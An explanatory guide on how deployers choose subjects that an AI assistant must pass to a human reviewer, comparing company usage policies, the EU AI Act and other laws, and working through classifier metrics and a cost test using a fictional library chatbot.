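# Choosing which topics an AI system must pass to a human

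## What is a category trigger for human review?

A category trigger is a rule that sends a case from an AI system to a human because of the case's subject or the act requested, regardless of the model's confidence. For example, a bank's chat assistant might give out branch opening hours itself but pass every question about a disputed loan to an employee. The deployer sets the rule. This is the organisation that uses the system with staff, customers or the public, and it is usually not the company that built the model.

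Deployers want category triggers because a language model's mistakes look much like its correct answers. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards institute's guidance on generative AI, calls confidently stated false content "confabulation". A reader who doesn't already know the answer will struggle to spot it. So the deployer decides in advance to hold certain kinds of answer until a person has reviewed them. Laws and AI companies already set some of these categories, and the deployer has to choose the rest.

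A fictional public library has a chat assistant that receives 10,000 questions a day (all figures for the library are illustrative). Most concern opening hours, renewals and homework, but a few would make an experienced librarian stop and think.

### One question, start to finish

Suppose a visitor's mother takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a dentist has just prescribed her an antibiotic. The visitor asks whether her mother should halve tonight's warfarin dose.

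The question first goes through the flagging classifier, the software that decides whether a question or answer falls in a trigger category. The classifier can be as simple as a list of keywords or as complex as a second language model working from a written definition. Here it flags the question as medical. The model still drafts an answer, since a reviewer can often correct a draft faster than write one, and the classifier can then check the draft too. If neither check had flagged anything, the draft would have gone straight to the visitor. Instead, it waits in a queue, and the visitor sees a notice that a person will reply.

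The handover is an escalation, in which the AI system passes the case to a person with authority to change, withhold or replace the answer. This is review before release, because the person acts before anyone receives or relies on the output. An employee who can only observe the answers is not reviewing them in this sense. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise requires, for high-risk advice, a qualified reviewer who can change the output before it reaches the individual.

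For most flagged questions, the librarian on duty approves or edits the draft and closes the case. She probably shouldn't do that with the warfarin question, because she is not a pharmacist. She withholds the draft and makes a referral, which means passing the case to someone outside the deployer, here a pharmacist or an out-of-hours medical line. The visitor's dose is due tonight, before the queue clears at nine the next morning, so the automatic notice should already include the medical line's phone number.

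Google researchers have built and tested nearly the whole sequence for medicine. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews patients but may not give them individualised medical advice. A separate guardrail agent screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice, making at most three attempts per turn. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both beside the transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This took about 40% less physician time than complete consultations by text had taken in an earlier study, which is a reasonable argument for letting the model draft first.

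Raters found no individualised advice in 90.0% of 60 simulated consultations with actors, so the screening failed in roughly six. Under the same restriction, the figure was 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and only 71.7% for primary care physicians. The screening covered one narrow category, with a careful definition and a prompt that the researchers had tuned on labelled dialogues. There is no obvious reason to expect better results from a library assistant that takes any question.

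### Refusals, disclaimers, audits and confidence scores

Several other safeguards resemble escalation, and deployers sometimes treat them as substitutes.

A refusal withholds an answer without involving a human. NIST suggests that organisations define which kinds of query an application should refuse, and for some acts refusal is clearly right. In a Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled drugs or changing treatment. But refusing to answer the warfarin question leaves the visitor without help. Librarians tend to make referrals instead. Draft guidance from AskAway (2026), a chat service for post-secondary libraries, tells staff to refer a question when it is out of scope, needs specialist knowledge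 or would take too long.

A disclaimer adds a warning to an AI system's answer but does not correct errors in it, such as a wrong dose. It may change who is blamed for those errors. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users. For high-risk uses, Anthropic asks for both a qualified reviewer and a notice that AI produced the advice, so the notice cannot replace the reviewer.

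An audit happens after someone has received the answer. The Utah pilot moves from review to audit by design. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician approves every prescription renewal in Phase One before it goes to a pharmacy. In Phase Two, a clinician checks each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in Phase Three, clinicians check a random sample. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, puts Phase One at 250 patients, Phase Two at 1,000, and Phase Three at a monthly check of 5–10% of renewals. A physician who spots a bad renewal in Phase One can prevent it, while in Phase Three, at the 5% rate, there is a one in twenty chance that a clinician will look at it.

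Whether that matters depends on how often the physician would have objected. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, all of them in Phase One, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians were Doctronic's own, and their disagreement with the other 9% doesn't prove that the system was wrong. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that the disagreements reported to it carried at most minor-to-moderate risk.

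The safeguard most similar to a category trigger is deferral based on the model's own confidence. The model estimates the probability *p* that its answer is right and passes the case to a person when *p* is below a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this threshold in *Act or Escalate?*. Acting leads to an average loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from an error, while escalating uses a person's time, which also counts as a loss. The model should therefore escalate whenever *p* is below 1 minus the ratio of the review loss to the error loss. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from a review, the threshold is 75%.

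The formula is fine, but it needs an accurate *p*. Across eight models and tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The models also began escalating at very different levels of accuracy. GPT-5-mini reached a 50% escalation rate only where its accuracy fell to about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that rate at 91%. Newer models have replaced these, so the exact figures will have changed, but a deployer could still greatly change its review load by swapping models, even if its rules stayed the same. Training can help. One model that learned to write out the cost calculation got nearly every decision right when the prompt included an accuracy figure, and about 84% right when it didn't.

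More recent models show a similar spread. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit patient records and state their confidence in each verdict, then looked for the policy that required the least clinician review. Without that review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But reaching 76% reliability required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

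A low confidence score also doesn't indicate whom the deployer should ask. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks they often could not complete. Using a confidence score alone prevented every premature start, but it led to the right kind of deferral in only 58.3% of cases, compared with 91.7% when the prompt listed the possible kinds. These percentages are rough because the test included only 24 such cases.

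Category triggers would still be useful even if a model were perfectly calibrated, because confidence reflects only the chance of error. A model might be rightly 99% sure about the warfarin dose, and the library could still have good reason to withhold the answer. A deployer can use both methods.

### Subject or act

The library could define its medical trigger by subject, so that it covers medicine, or by act, so that it covers something like "advising this person on a dose".

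"How does warfarin work?" falls under the subject but not the act, while the question about tonight's dose falls under both. A subject classifier may label a request for grapefruit recipes for someone on statins as cookery, but a reply that says how much grapefruit is safe for that person is medical advice. The model could also just list recipes, so a trigger defined by act has to check the draft reply as well as the question. Vedadi and colleagues screened replies for much the same reason, since patients push for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may supply one.

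Professional practice mostly sets limits by what is done, such as giving advice, rather than by topic. RUSA's *Health and Medical Reference Guidelines* (2015), from the American Library Association's reference division, tell staff to find authoritative health sources for users but never to interpret or recommend diagnoses or treatments. The Texas State Law Library's *Best Practices for Using AI in Legal Research* (2026) accepts AI tools for basic explanations of legal concepts but not for legal advice. Anthropic's trigger for human review includes adjusting a dose but exempts explaining how a treatment works.

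An act trigger is attractive for a library because holding every medical question would obstruct a service that libraries exist to provide, and RUSA counts free access to health information among users' rights. But an act trigger misses some errors that a subject trigger would catch. If the assistant misstates the maximum daily dose of paracetamol in a general explanation, the act trigger doesn't fire because the assistant has advised no one in particular, yet anyone who reads the answer may act on it.

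### Three reasons for listing a category

The definition that suits a category depends on why the deployer wants it on the list. There are three separate reasons, which people often confuse.

Some topics go to a human because an error would do serious harm. On dosing, for example, the model may be right nearly every time, but a rare mistake can put someone in hospital. The relevant evidence is about how bad the injury would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person would notice the mistake before acting on it.

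A deployer may make a category a trigger because the model is often wrong in it, even if the harm is modest. The University of Calgary library's chatbot told a user that a book already declared lost could not be returned. This was false, and the true answer depended on at least fifteen different circumstances. The harm at stake was only fines and annoyance, but OCLC Research's *Implementing an AI reference chatbot at the University of Calgary Library* recounts that the staff wrote a rule for such questions. Any question with words like "lost" and "book" now gets a reply that directs the user to library staff by email. To choose categories on this basis, a deployer needs a measured error rate on its own users' questions. Calgary's team had a source for one because it grades the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 every week, an audit that led to this trigger. A deployer might also list a language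 as a category, since NIST warns that models may perform less well in languages other than English and in certain dialects.

*The deployer has no authority to speak on the matter.* Suppose a visitor asks the assistant to explain a funeral song in the library's sound archive, recorded decades ago by members of an Indigenous nation. Even if the draft is accurate in every detail, the library may not have the authority to give that explanation, or to give it to just anyone. Checking accuracy can't settle this, so the library has to find out who is entitled to decide and what they have decided. Professional licensing is a more familiar example. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

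The usual definition of risk covers harm and error but not authority. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Some categories rest on more than one reason (dosing involves both harm and licensing), and recording those reasons is useful because some can stop applying while others remain. For example, a better model can remove the need for the rule about lost books. Neither a better model nor a reviewer from the library's own staff can remove the need for the rule about the funeral song, because the reviewer has no more authority in the matter than the software.

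### The basic measures

Say the library lists one category, advice to a person about their own or a relative's medication. Of the day's 10,000 questions, 100 truly belong to it. The classifier sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in the category | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Outside the category | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All questions | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

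The *base rate* is the share of all cases that belong to the category, 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of those cases that the classifier flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases outside the category that the classifier flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category, 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

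A classifier that catches nine in ten true cases and wrongly flags only one in fifty outside cases still fills more than two thirds of the queue with questions that didn't need to be there. Because the base rate is low, with 99 outside cases for every true one, the small fraction wrongly flagged outnumbers the true cases caught. For a category ten times rarer, with 10 true cases a day, the same classifier would flag 9 of them along with about 200 outside cases, and precision would drop to roughly 4%.

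"False positive" can have opposite meanings in different papers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, calls an output "positive" when the system accepts it without review, so a false positive is an error that the system lets through. For the library's classifier, a false positive is an innocent question held for review.

The library can calculate precision from its own queue because reviewers see every flagged case. Recall is harder to calculate because the 10 missed cases, true cases that the classifier did not flag, are among 9,712 questions that nobody reviewed. Finding them takes deliberate checking. The 90% recall on medication also doesn't measure whether the library has a missing category, a sensitive subject for which no trigger exists. If the library never thought to list the funeral song, that question is one of the other 9,702 and counts as a correct result.

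## Which subjects already require a human?

The library must pass some subjects to a human because the law or its contract with the model's supplier requires it. It should read these requirements before writing its own list, because ignoring them can lead to a fine or loss of access to the model. It shouldn't treat them as complete, though, because nobody wrote them with a library in mind.

### Anthropic's eleven areas

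Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies to businesses that build on Claude, the company's model, and to the people who use what they build. It also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*. The policy would still apply to the library if it bought a Claude-based assistant from another vendor.

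The policy's review rule applies to recommendations in eleven areas. Three involve advice to an individual. The legal area covers advice on someone's rights or liability and the preparation of documents for them to sign or file. The medical area covers diagnosis, the interpretation of symptoms or test results, and any change to a treatment or dose. The financial area covers recommendations of particular investments and advice on a person's own taxes. The other eight mostly involve decisions about a person: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication (including immigration and asylum).

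A library will get requests in the advice areas more often, sometimes where it doesn't expect them. For example, the list covers a visitor who asks whether she can deduct her home office, or who wants the assistant to fill in her reply to an eviction notice.

Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer for decisions as well as advice, and the reviewer must check a decision before anyone carries it out. A qualified reviewer has the training or experience to judge an output in the field, holds a licence if the law requires one for the activity, and remains responsible for the result. By this definition, the librarian on duty can't clear the warfarin draft, even if her edits are sensible.

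The list excludes some related topics, which the assistant may handle without a reviewer. It may explain what a law provides or how investing works, as long as it doesn't apply the explanation to the visitor's circumstances. It may also provide wellness content on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise, and help someone understand advice that a qualified person has already given her. If the visitor had pasted in a note from her mother's pharmacist and asked what the clotting measure "INR" meant, the assistant could have answered by itself. If she had then asked whether her mother's INR was too high, it would have needed a reviewer. People move between these kinds of question within a single chat, so the library has to apply the rule to each message rather than to the whole conversation.

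Anthropic also exempts some decisions that are entirely in the individual's favour. Where the law permits, a deployer can act without human review to pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify. Loans, tenancies, jobs and university places aren't exempt, presumably because a loan can hurt the borrower and because giving a flat, job or university place to one applicant can mean rejecting another. Yet a public benefit can also hurt its recipient, because an agency that pays someone by mistake may later demand the money back.

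Where Claude controls hardware that could injure someone, such as a vehicle or an infusion pump, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, but nobody has to approve each movement in advance. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, must also enforce limits on things like speed, force or dose.

### How Anthropic's list changed

The list of subjects that require a human started with legal, medical and financial advice. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, required professional review only from businesses that gave consumers such advice. It banned automated decisions on credit, jobs or housing, so it had no review rule for them.

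The June 2024 version replaced this with seven "high-risk use cases": law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically generated media content. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now "Usage Policy")* explains that the company separated out uses with an elevated risk of harm and attached additional requirements to them. Loan approvals, CV screening and lease decisions also moved from the banned list to the reviewed list, so the policy became less strict in those areas even though the list grew longer. Suppliers that name more areas are therefore not necessarily stricter.

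In August 2025 Anthropic announced a narrower scope for its high-risk requirements, effective that September. They would apply only to consumer-facing outputs, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) records the wording as "specific consumer-facing use cases". A bank's customer chatbot clearly fell within that scope, but an employer that used Claude to rank applicants for its own personnel department could at least argue that the requirements didn't apply, since no consumer saw the output.

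That argument no longer works under the November 2026 text. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation, and the employment entry expressly includes screening, ranking and rejecting candidates. Internal drafting and research stay exempt as long as they aren't the final recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, and Cornelißen likewise reports that the duties are the same as before, but the change looks substantive for the employer.

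Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that the high-risk uses no longer include automatically generated content for publication. Until November, if the library had let Claude write and publish short local histories on its website, the policy would have required a qualified professional to read them first. Now it doesn't, although the general ban on spreading misleading information remains.

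### OpenAI's twelve areas and its licence rule

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's. It forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas unless a human reviews them, and gives twelve examples of such areas. Nine have counterparts on Anthropic's list: law, medicine, insurance, housing, jobs, education, finance (including credit), essential public services and migration. The other three are critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, and a combined entry for national security, intelligence and policing.

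The October 2025 version, which ConductAtlas also preserves, had thirteen areas. OpenAI later merged national security with law enforcement and added intelligence, but it didn't drop any area.

The words "in areas such as" introduce OpenAI's list, so it isn't exhaustive. A step is covered if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. A deployer using Claude can check its use against eleven definitions, while a deployer using an OpenAI model has to judge its use by its effects. Judging by effects makes it harder to overlook a use that isn't listed, but also harder to be sure the judgement is right.

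The 2025 text referred to high-stakes "decisions", whereas the new one refers to "actions" and includes transactions and submissions. The new wording suits software that does things for people. Suppose the library's assistant could submit a visitor's application for housing benefit. Nobody has decided anything about her yet, but a wrong figure in the form could keep her from getting the benefit. OpenAI now requires a human to review such a submission. Anthropic's list applies less directly, because its public benefits entry covers decisions on eligibility and amounts, which the assistant isn't making.

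A separate OpenAI rule covers tailored advice that requires a licence. The older wording, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, barred the "provision" of such advice. The new wording is aimed at people who build or offer tools that advise others. It does not seem to restrict someone who asks ChatGPT about her own lease, but it does seem to restrict a library that offers an assistant to the public. OpenAI also forbids any suggestion that the AI itself holds a professional credential.

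This rule is hard to apply because it depends on licensing law, which varies. In most US states, anyone may prepare tax returns for pay without a state licence, so the visitor's question about her home office may fall outside OpenAI's licence rule, although Anthropic names tax advice. OpenAI also leaves "appropriate involvement" undefined. It could mean that a pharmacist reads every answer about a dose, or that a pharmacist helped to design the service. A cautious deployer would assume that it means reading the answers.

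The companies differ most on policing. Anthropic bans the use of its products to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, including whom to investigate or arrest. The ban applies even with a human reviewer, so policing isn't on Anthropic's list of areas that require human review. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or if its use is on a list of high-risk uses. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the laws on toys, machinery and medical devices as examples of the product laws that apply.

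That list is the European Union's *Annex III*, which has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries under these broad headings are specific. Essential services, for instance, includes systems that judge creditworthiness (except those for detecting fraud), systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance (but not car or home insurance), and systems that triage emergency patients.

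The eight headings cover almost no advice to the public. The legal entry covers systems that help judges or arbitrators, not a chatbot that tells tenants their rights. The product route would more likely cover a medical chatbot, if it counts as a medical device. The library's assistant falls under none of the headings if it only answers questions. If the library used the same model to filter applications for a librarian's job, the employment entry would apply.

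Even a listed use can escape. Under Article 6(3), a system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it can meet that condition in four ways:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
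- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles individuals, which is always high-risk. The provider decides whether an exception applies, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law from July 2026, simplified the registration but kept the duty to document the assessment. These exceptions resemble Anthropic's for internal drafting and fixed rules. Both sets are meant to exempt the clerical work around a decision but not the decision itself, and both leave the classification to a company with an interest in the result.

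Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires less than review before release. One supervisor who watches a recruitment system and can override it might satisfy the article, even if she never reads most of the rejections. The Act requires approval of individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in policing, migration or border control where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

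None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendments moved the start date for the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the duties on AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

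The Act's interpretation is also unsettled. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them, which would give them much the same effect as binding rules for most deployers.

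### Laws for particular decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It doesn't list specific subjects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result, so a human may become involved only after the decision, and only if the person asks.

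In its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The judgment makes it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the software and the decision.

US states have adopted narrower rules that specify which profession must decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs health plans and insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Approvals can be automatic, much as under Anthropic's later exemption for favourable decisions.

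Illinois restricts a service, therapy, rather than a type of decision. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* summarises the state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025, which prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers it. A chatbot may not conduct therapeutic conversation, and it needs a clinician's oversight to recommend treatment or draw up a therapy plan. The act doesn't cover religious counselling or peer support. Illinois licenses therapists but not priests, though a distressed person may be just as vulnerable with a chatbot that imitates either. Nevada and Utah also ban or strictly regulate AI therapy.

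China's rules on the same danger depend on the user's state. They cover human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, and took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of December 2025 would have required a human to take over the conversation, and the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact, when a user expressed a clear intention to commit suicide or self-harm. The final measures require the provider to intervene and to contact the guardian or emergency contact.

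The draft required both an escalation and a referral, while the final rule keeps the referral and leaves the form of the intervention more open. The wording may have changed because a human takeover needs trained staff around the clock, for services with enormous numbers of users, whereas software can send a message to a relative. But a frightened user may now get an automated reply and a call to a parent she didn't want to involve. Even the referral would be hard to copy for an anonymous service like the library's, because the library doesn't know whom to call.

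### What the lists share and what they leave out

In the table, "review" means the company requires a human to review the output or action. "Listed" means Annex III names the use, so Article 14 oversight will apply from December 2027 unless an exception applies. The GDPR has no column because Article 22 can apply in any row that involves a decision about a person.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Annex III | Narrower laws |
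|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Review | Review; licence rule | Not listed | Illinois, for therapy |
| Access to healthcare | Review | Review | Public services and emergency triage | California, for denials of care |
| Legal advice | Review | Review; licence rule | Not listed | None covered here |
| Courts and disputes | Review; criminal justice banned | Review | Listed | None covered here |
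| Investment and tax advice | Review | Review; licence rule where a licence exists | Not listed | None covered here |
| Credit | Review | Review | Listed | None covered here |
| Insurance | Review | Review | Life and health only | California, for denials of care |
| Housing | Review | Review | Only as a public benefit | None covered here |
| Employment | Review | Review | Listed | None covered here |
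| Education | Review | Review | Listed | None covered here |
| Public benefits | Review | Review | Listed | None covered here |
| Migration | Review | Review | Listed | None covered here |
| Policing | Banned | Review and OpenAI's approval | Listed | None covered here |
| Critical infrastructure | Stop control for hazardous equipment | Review | Listed | None covered here |
| User at risk of suicide | No review rule | No review rule | Not listed | China, for human-like services |
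| Cultural and Indigenous knowledge | No review rule | No review rule | Not listed | None covered here |

Health, law, money, work, housing and public benefits come up most often, followed closely by education and migration. Agreement is strongest on decisions about a person. The two companies are stricter than the EU about advice, which is most of what a library's assistant gives.

These sources should not be counted as independent, because OpenAI's drafters probably consulted the AI Act. "Product safety components" is an odd phrase to find in a chatbot company's terms, but safety components of products are a central concept in the Act. OpenAI's "essential government services" is also close to the Act's "essential public services". Baker Donelson is right that a regulatory consensus matches the two companies' policies, but some of the agreement may come from copying.

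### Harm, liability or licensing?

Licensing largely explains which areas of advice require a human. Anthropic began in 2023 with law, medicine and finance, where professionals commonly need a licence, and OpenAI's rule on advice is defined by whether the advice requires one. Licensing doesn't explain the decision areas well, because decisions such as rejecting a job applicant don't require a licence.

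Those areas are more consistent with a concern about legal liability. In the United States, separate federal statutes have for decades let people sue over discrimination in employment, housing and credit. A company whose model helped to reject an applicant has an interest in making someone else responsible for the rejection. Anthropic's policy leaves responsibility with the qualified reviewer. OpenAI's licence wording, which Bloomberg Government covered in an article on liability, may serve the same purpose, since OpenAI said it hadn't changed how its model behaves. OpenAI's role has also shrunk. According to its changelog, developers needed the company's approval for their applications until October 2022, whereas most deployers now have to arrange human review themselves.

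Harm also partly determines which subjects require a human. The difference in harm to the patient easily explains why California and Anthropic let software approve care but not refuse it, which licensing and fear of lawsuits don't fully explain. But if harm were the only criterion, a user who says she is about to kill herself would be near the top of both companies' lists. Both companies forbid the promotion of self-harm, and Anthropic requires review of mental health assessment and treatment, yet neither list requires a general-purpose assistant to bring in a person at that moment. The misstated paracetamol dose is exempt too, because it comes in a general explanation.

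Licensing and liability most plausibly determine which broad areas these lists cover, and harm to an identifiable individual then determines the details within them. Measured error doesn't appear to play a part. None of the lists includes a subject because models often get it wrong, or names a language that they handle poorly. A supplier could hardly have known that the University of Calgary's chatbot would give bad answers about lost books, so a deployer will have to find such categories in its own records.

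None of these tests covers cultural and Indigenous knowledge. Explaining the funeral song in the library's archive isn't a decision about the visitor's credit or health, and no state licenses people to explain it. A lawsuit is unlikely, and both companies' rules on intellectual property may not help, because the copyright in an old recording may belong to the collector who made it, or to nobody. None of the lists covers the separate question of whether the nation has authority over the explanation. Anthropic's old entry for published media content would have come closest if the library had put the explanation on its website. Even then, the reviewer would have been "a qualified professional in that field", possibly an editor who had never spoken to anyone from the nation.

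## How should a deployer decide whether to add a category?

The library has to accept the categories that the law and its supplier impose. Any other category has to earn its place, because every review takes up someone's time and keeps a visitor waiting. The basic test is to review a category when

(pA − pH) × L > r + d

Here pA is the harmful error rate without review, pH is the rate with review, L is the average loss from one harmful error, r is the cost of one review, and d is the loss from the delay. The expected loss per case is pA × L without review and pH × L + r + d with it. Review is worthwhile when the second total is smaller.

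### Estimating the terms

To estimate pA, the library could take 300 recent drafts on medication and ask a pharmacist to mark each one that could hurt someone who followed it, ignoring drafts that are only clumsily worded. If she marks six, pA is about 2%, although with a sample this small the true rate could easily be as low as 0.7% or as high as 4.3%. The drafts should be answers to the library's own visitors, because a model's score on a medical exam is a poor guide to how it handles a question from someone who only half remembers their prescription.

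pH needs a second round. The person who would do the reviewing works through the same drafts, without seeing the marks, and someone at least as qualified grades what that person would have sent out. It is tempting to skip this and put pH at zero, but reviewers miss errors and occasionally add them.

L involves the most guesswork. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, and the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay. By those estimates, a review cost about 64% as much as an error. This method leaves out the harm to the person who sees the harmful video, though it may be a sensible way to run a platform. A library that used it would put the loss from a wrong warfarin dose at close to nothing, because the visitor would probably keep using the library. L should include the losses of everyone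 affected. It is also an average, so if one dosing error in ten leads to a $50,000 hospital stay and the rest cause no harm, L is $5,000.

The review cost r is easy to estimate. Ten minutes of a pharmacist's time at $60 an hour is $10. The delay cost d includes at least the inconvenience of waiting, say $2, but can be much larger when the visitor needs the answer tonight.

### Three library categories

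The table applies the test to three categories. Ceremonial knowledge, such as the meaning of the funeral song, appears twice because the library could use either of two reviewers. All the figures are illustrative.

| Category and reviewer | pA | pH | L | Loss prevented per case | r + d | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication, pharmacist | 2% | 0.5% | $5,000 | $75 | $12 | Yes |
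| Opening hours, librarian | 1% | 0.2% | $5 | $0.04 | $2 | No |
| Ceremonial knowledge, general reviewer | 10% | 9% | $1,000 | $10 | $12 | No |
| Ceremonial knowledge, community reviewer | 10% | 1% | $1,000 | $90 | $40 | Yes |

Medication easily passes this test. The library doesn't need a good estimate of L, because review is worthwhile whenever L is above $800, which is the $12 cost divided by the 1.5-percentage-point fall in errors. Calculating this break-even value is often easier than defending an exact estimate of L.

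Delay could still cancel the benefit of review. Some visitors who are told to wait until morning might guess and take a wrong dose that the assistant's draft would have prevented. If each wrong dose costs $5,000, the whole benefit disappears once about 1.3% of visitors do this. The category is therefore worthwhile partly because the library's automatic notice gives the phone number of the out-of-hours medical line.

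The table also assumes that the classifier flags only real cases. The library's classifier flags 288 questions to catch 90 real cases, so the library pays for about three reviews per real case, which raises the cost of each from $12 to about $38. Medication still passes, and would until only 16% of flagged questions were real cases.

Questions about opening hours fall far short of justifying a category, because four cents pays for about five seconds of a librarian's time at $30 an hour. If the assistant gets closing times wrong, the library should correct the timetable the assistant reads.

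For ceremonial knowledge, the result depends on who reviews. A harmful error here is an explanation that is wrong, or that the nation would not have allowed the library to give. A general reviewer can look up a date or a place name, but she can't tell what the nation permits, so she leaves nearly all the errors in place. A community reviewer, whom the nation recognises as entitled to speak on the matter, costs more than three times as much and prevents nine times the loss. If the library had run its trial with its own staff, it would have wrongly concluded that the category wasn't worth listing, because those reviewers couldn't catch most of the errors. If a candidate category fails because pH is close to pA, the deployer should look for a better reviewer before dropping it.

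### Deferring case by case

A category trigger treats every question in the category alike, although some are surely much easier for the assistant than others. The alternative is to decide each case separately. The theory for that goes back to Chow's 1970 reject rule, which lets a program that recognises patterns, such as handwritten letters, decline to answer. The program answers only if its probability of being right reaches a threshold, which is 1 minus the ratio of the review loss to the error loss. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju later derived the same threshold for language models. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a program with a threshold of 80% doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because it would answer either way.

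Chow's rule has no term for pH, so the penalty for declining is the same no matter who takes over or how badly they do. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the reviewer's own expected loss on the case, an approach they called "learning to defer". Their example is a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it should pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain guess. They also prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case. The cost test above applies learning to defer to a whole category.

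It is harder to apply to single cases, because the system has to learn where both the reviewer and the model are weak. Madras and colleagues used simulated reviewers, partly because data on real ones are hard to get. After a year, the library might have only a few dozen decisions from its community reviewer.

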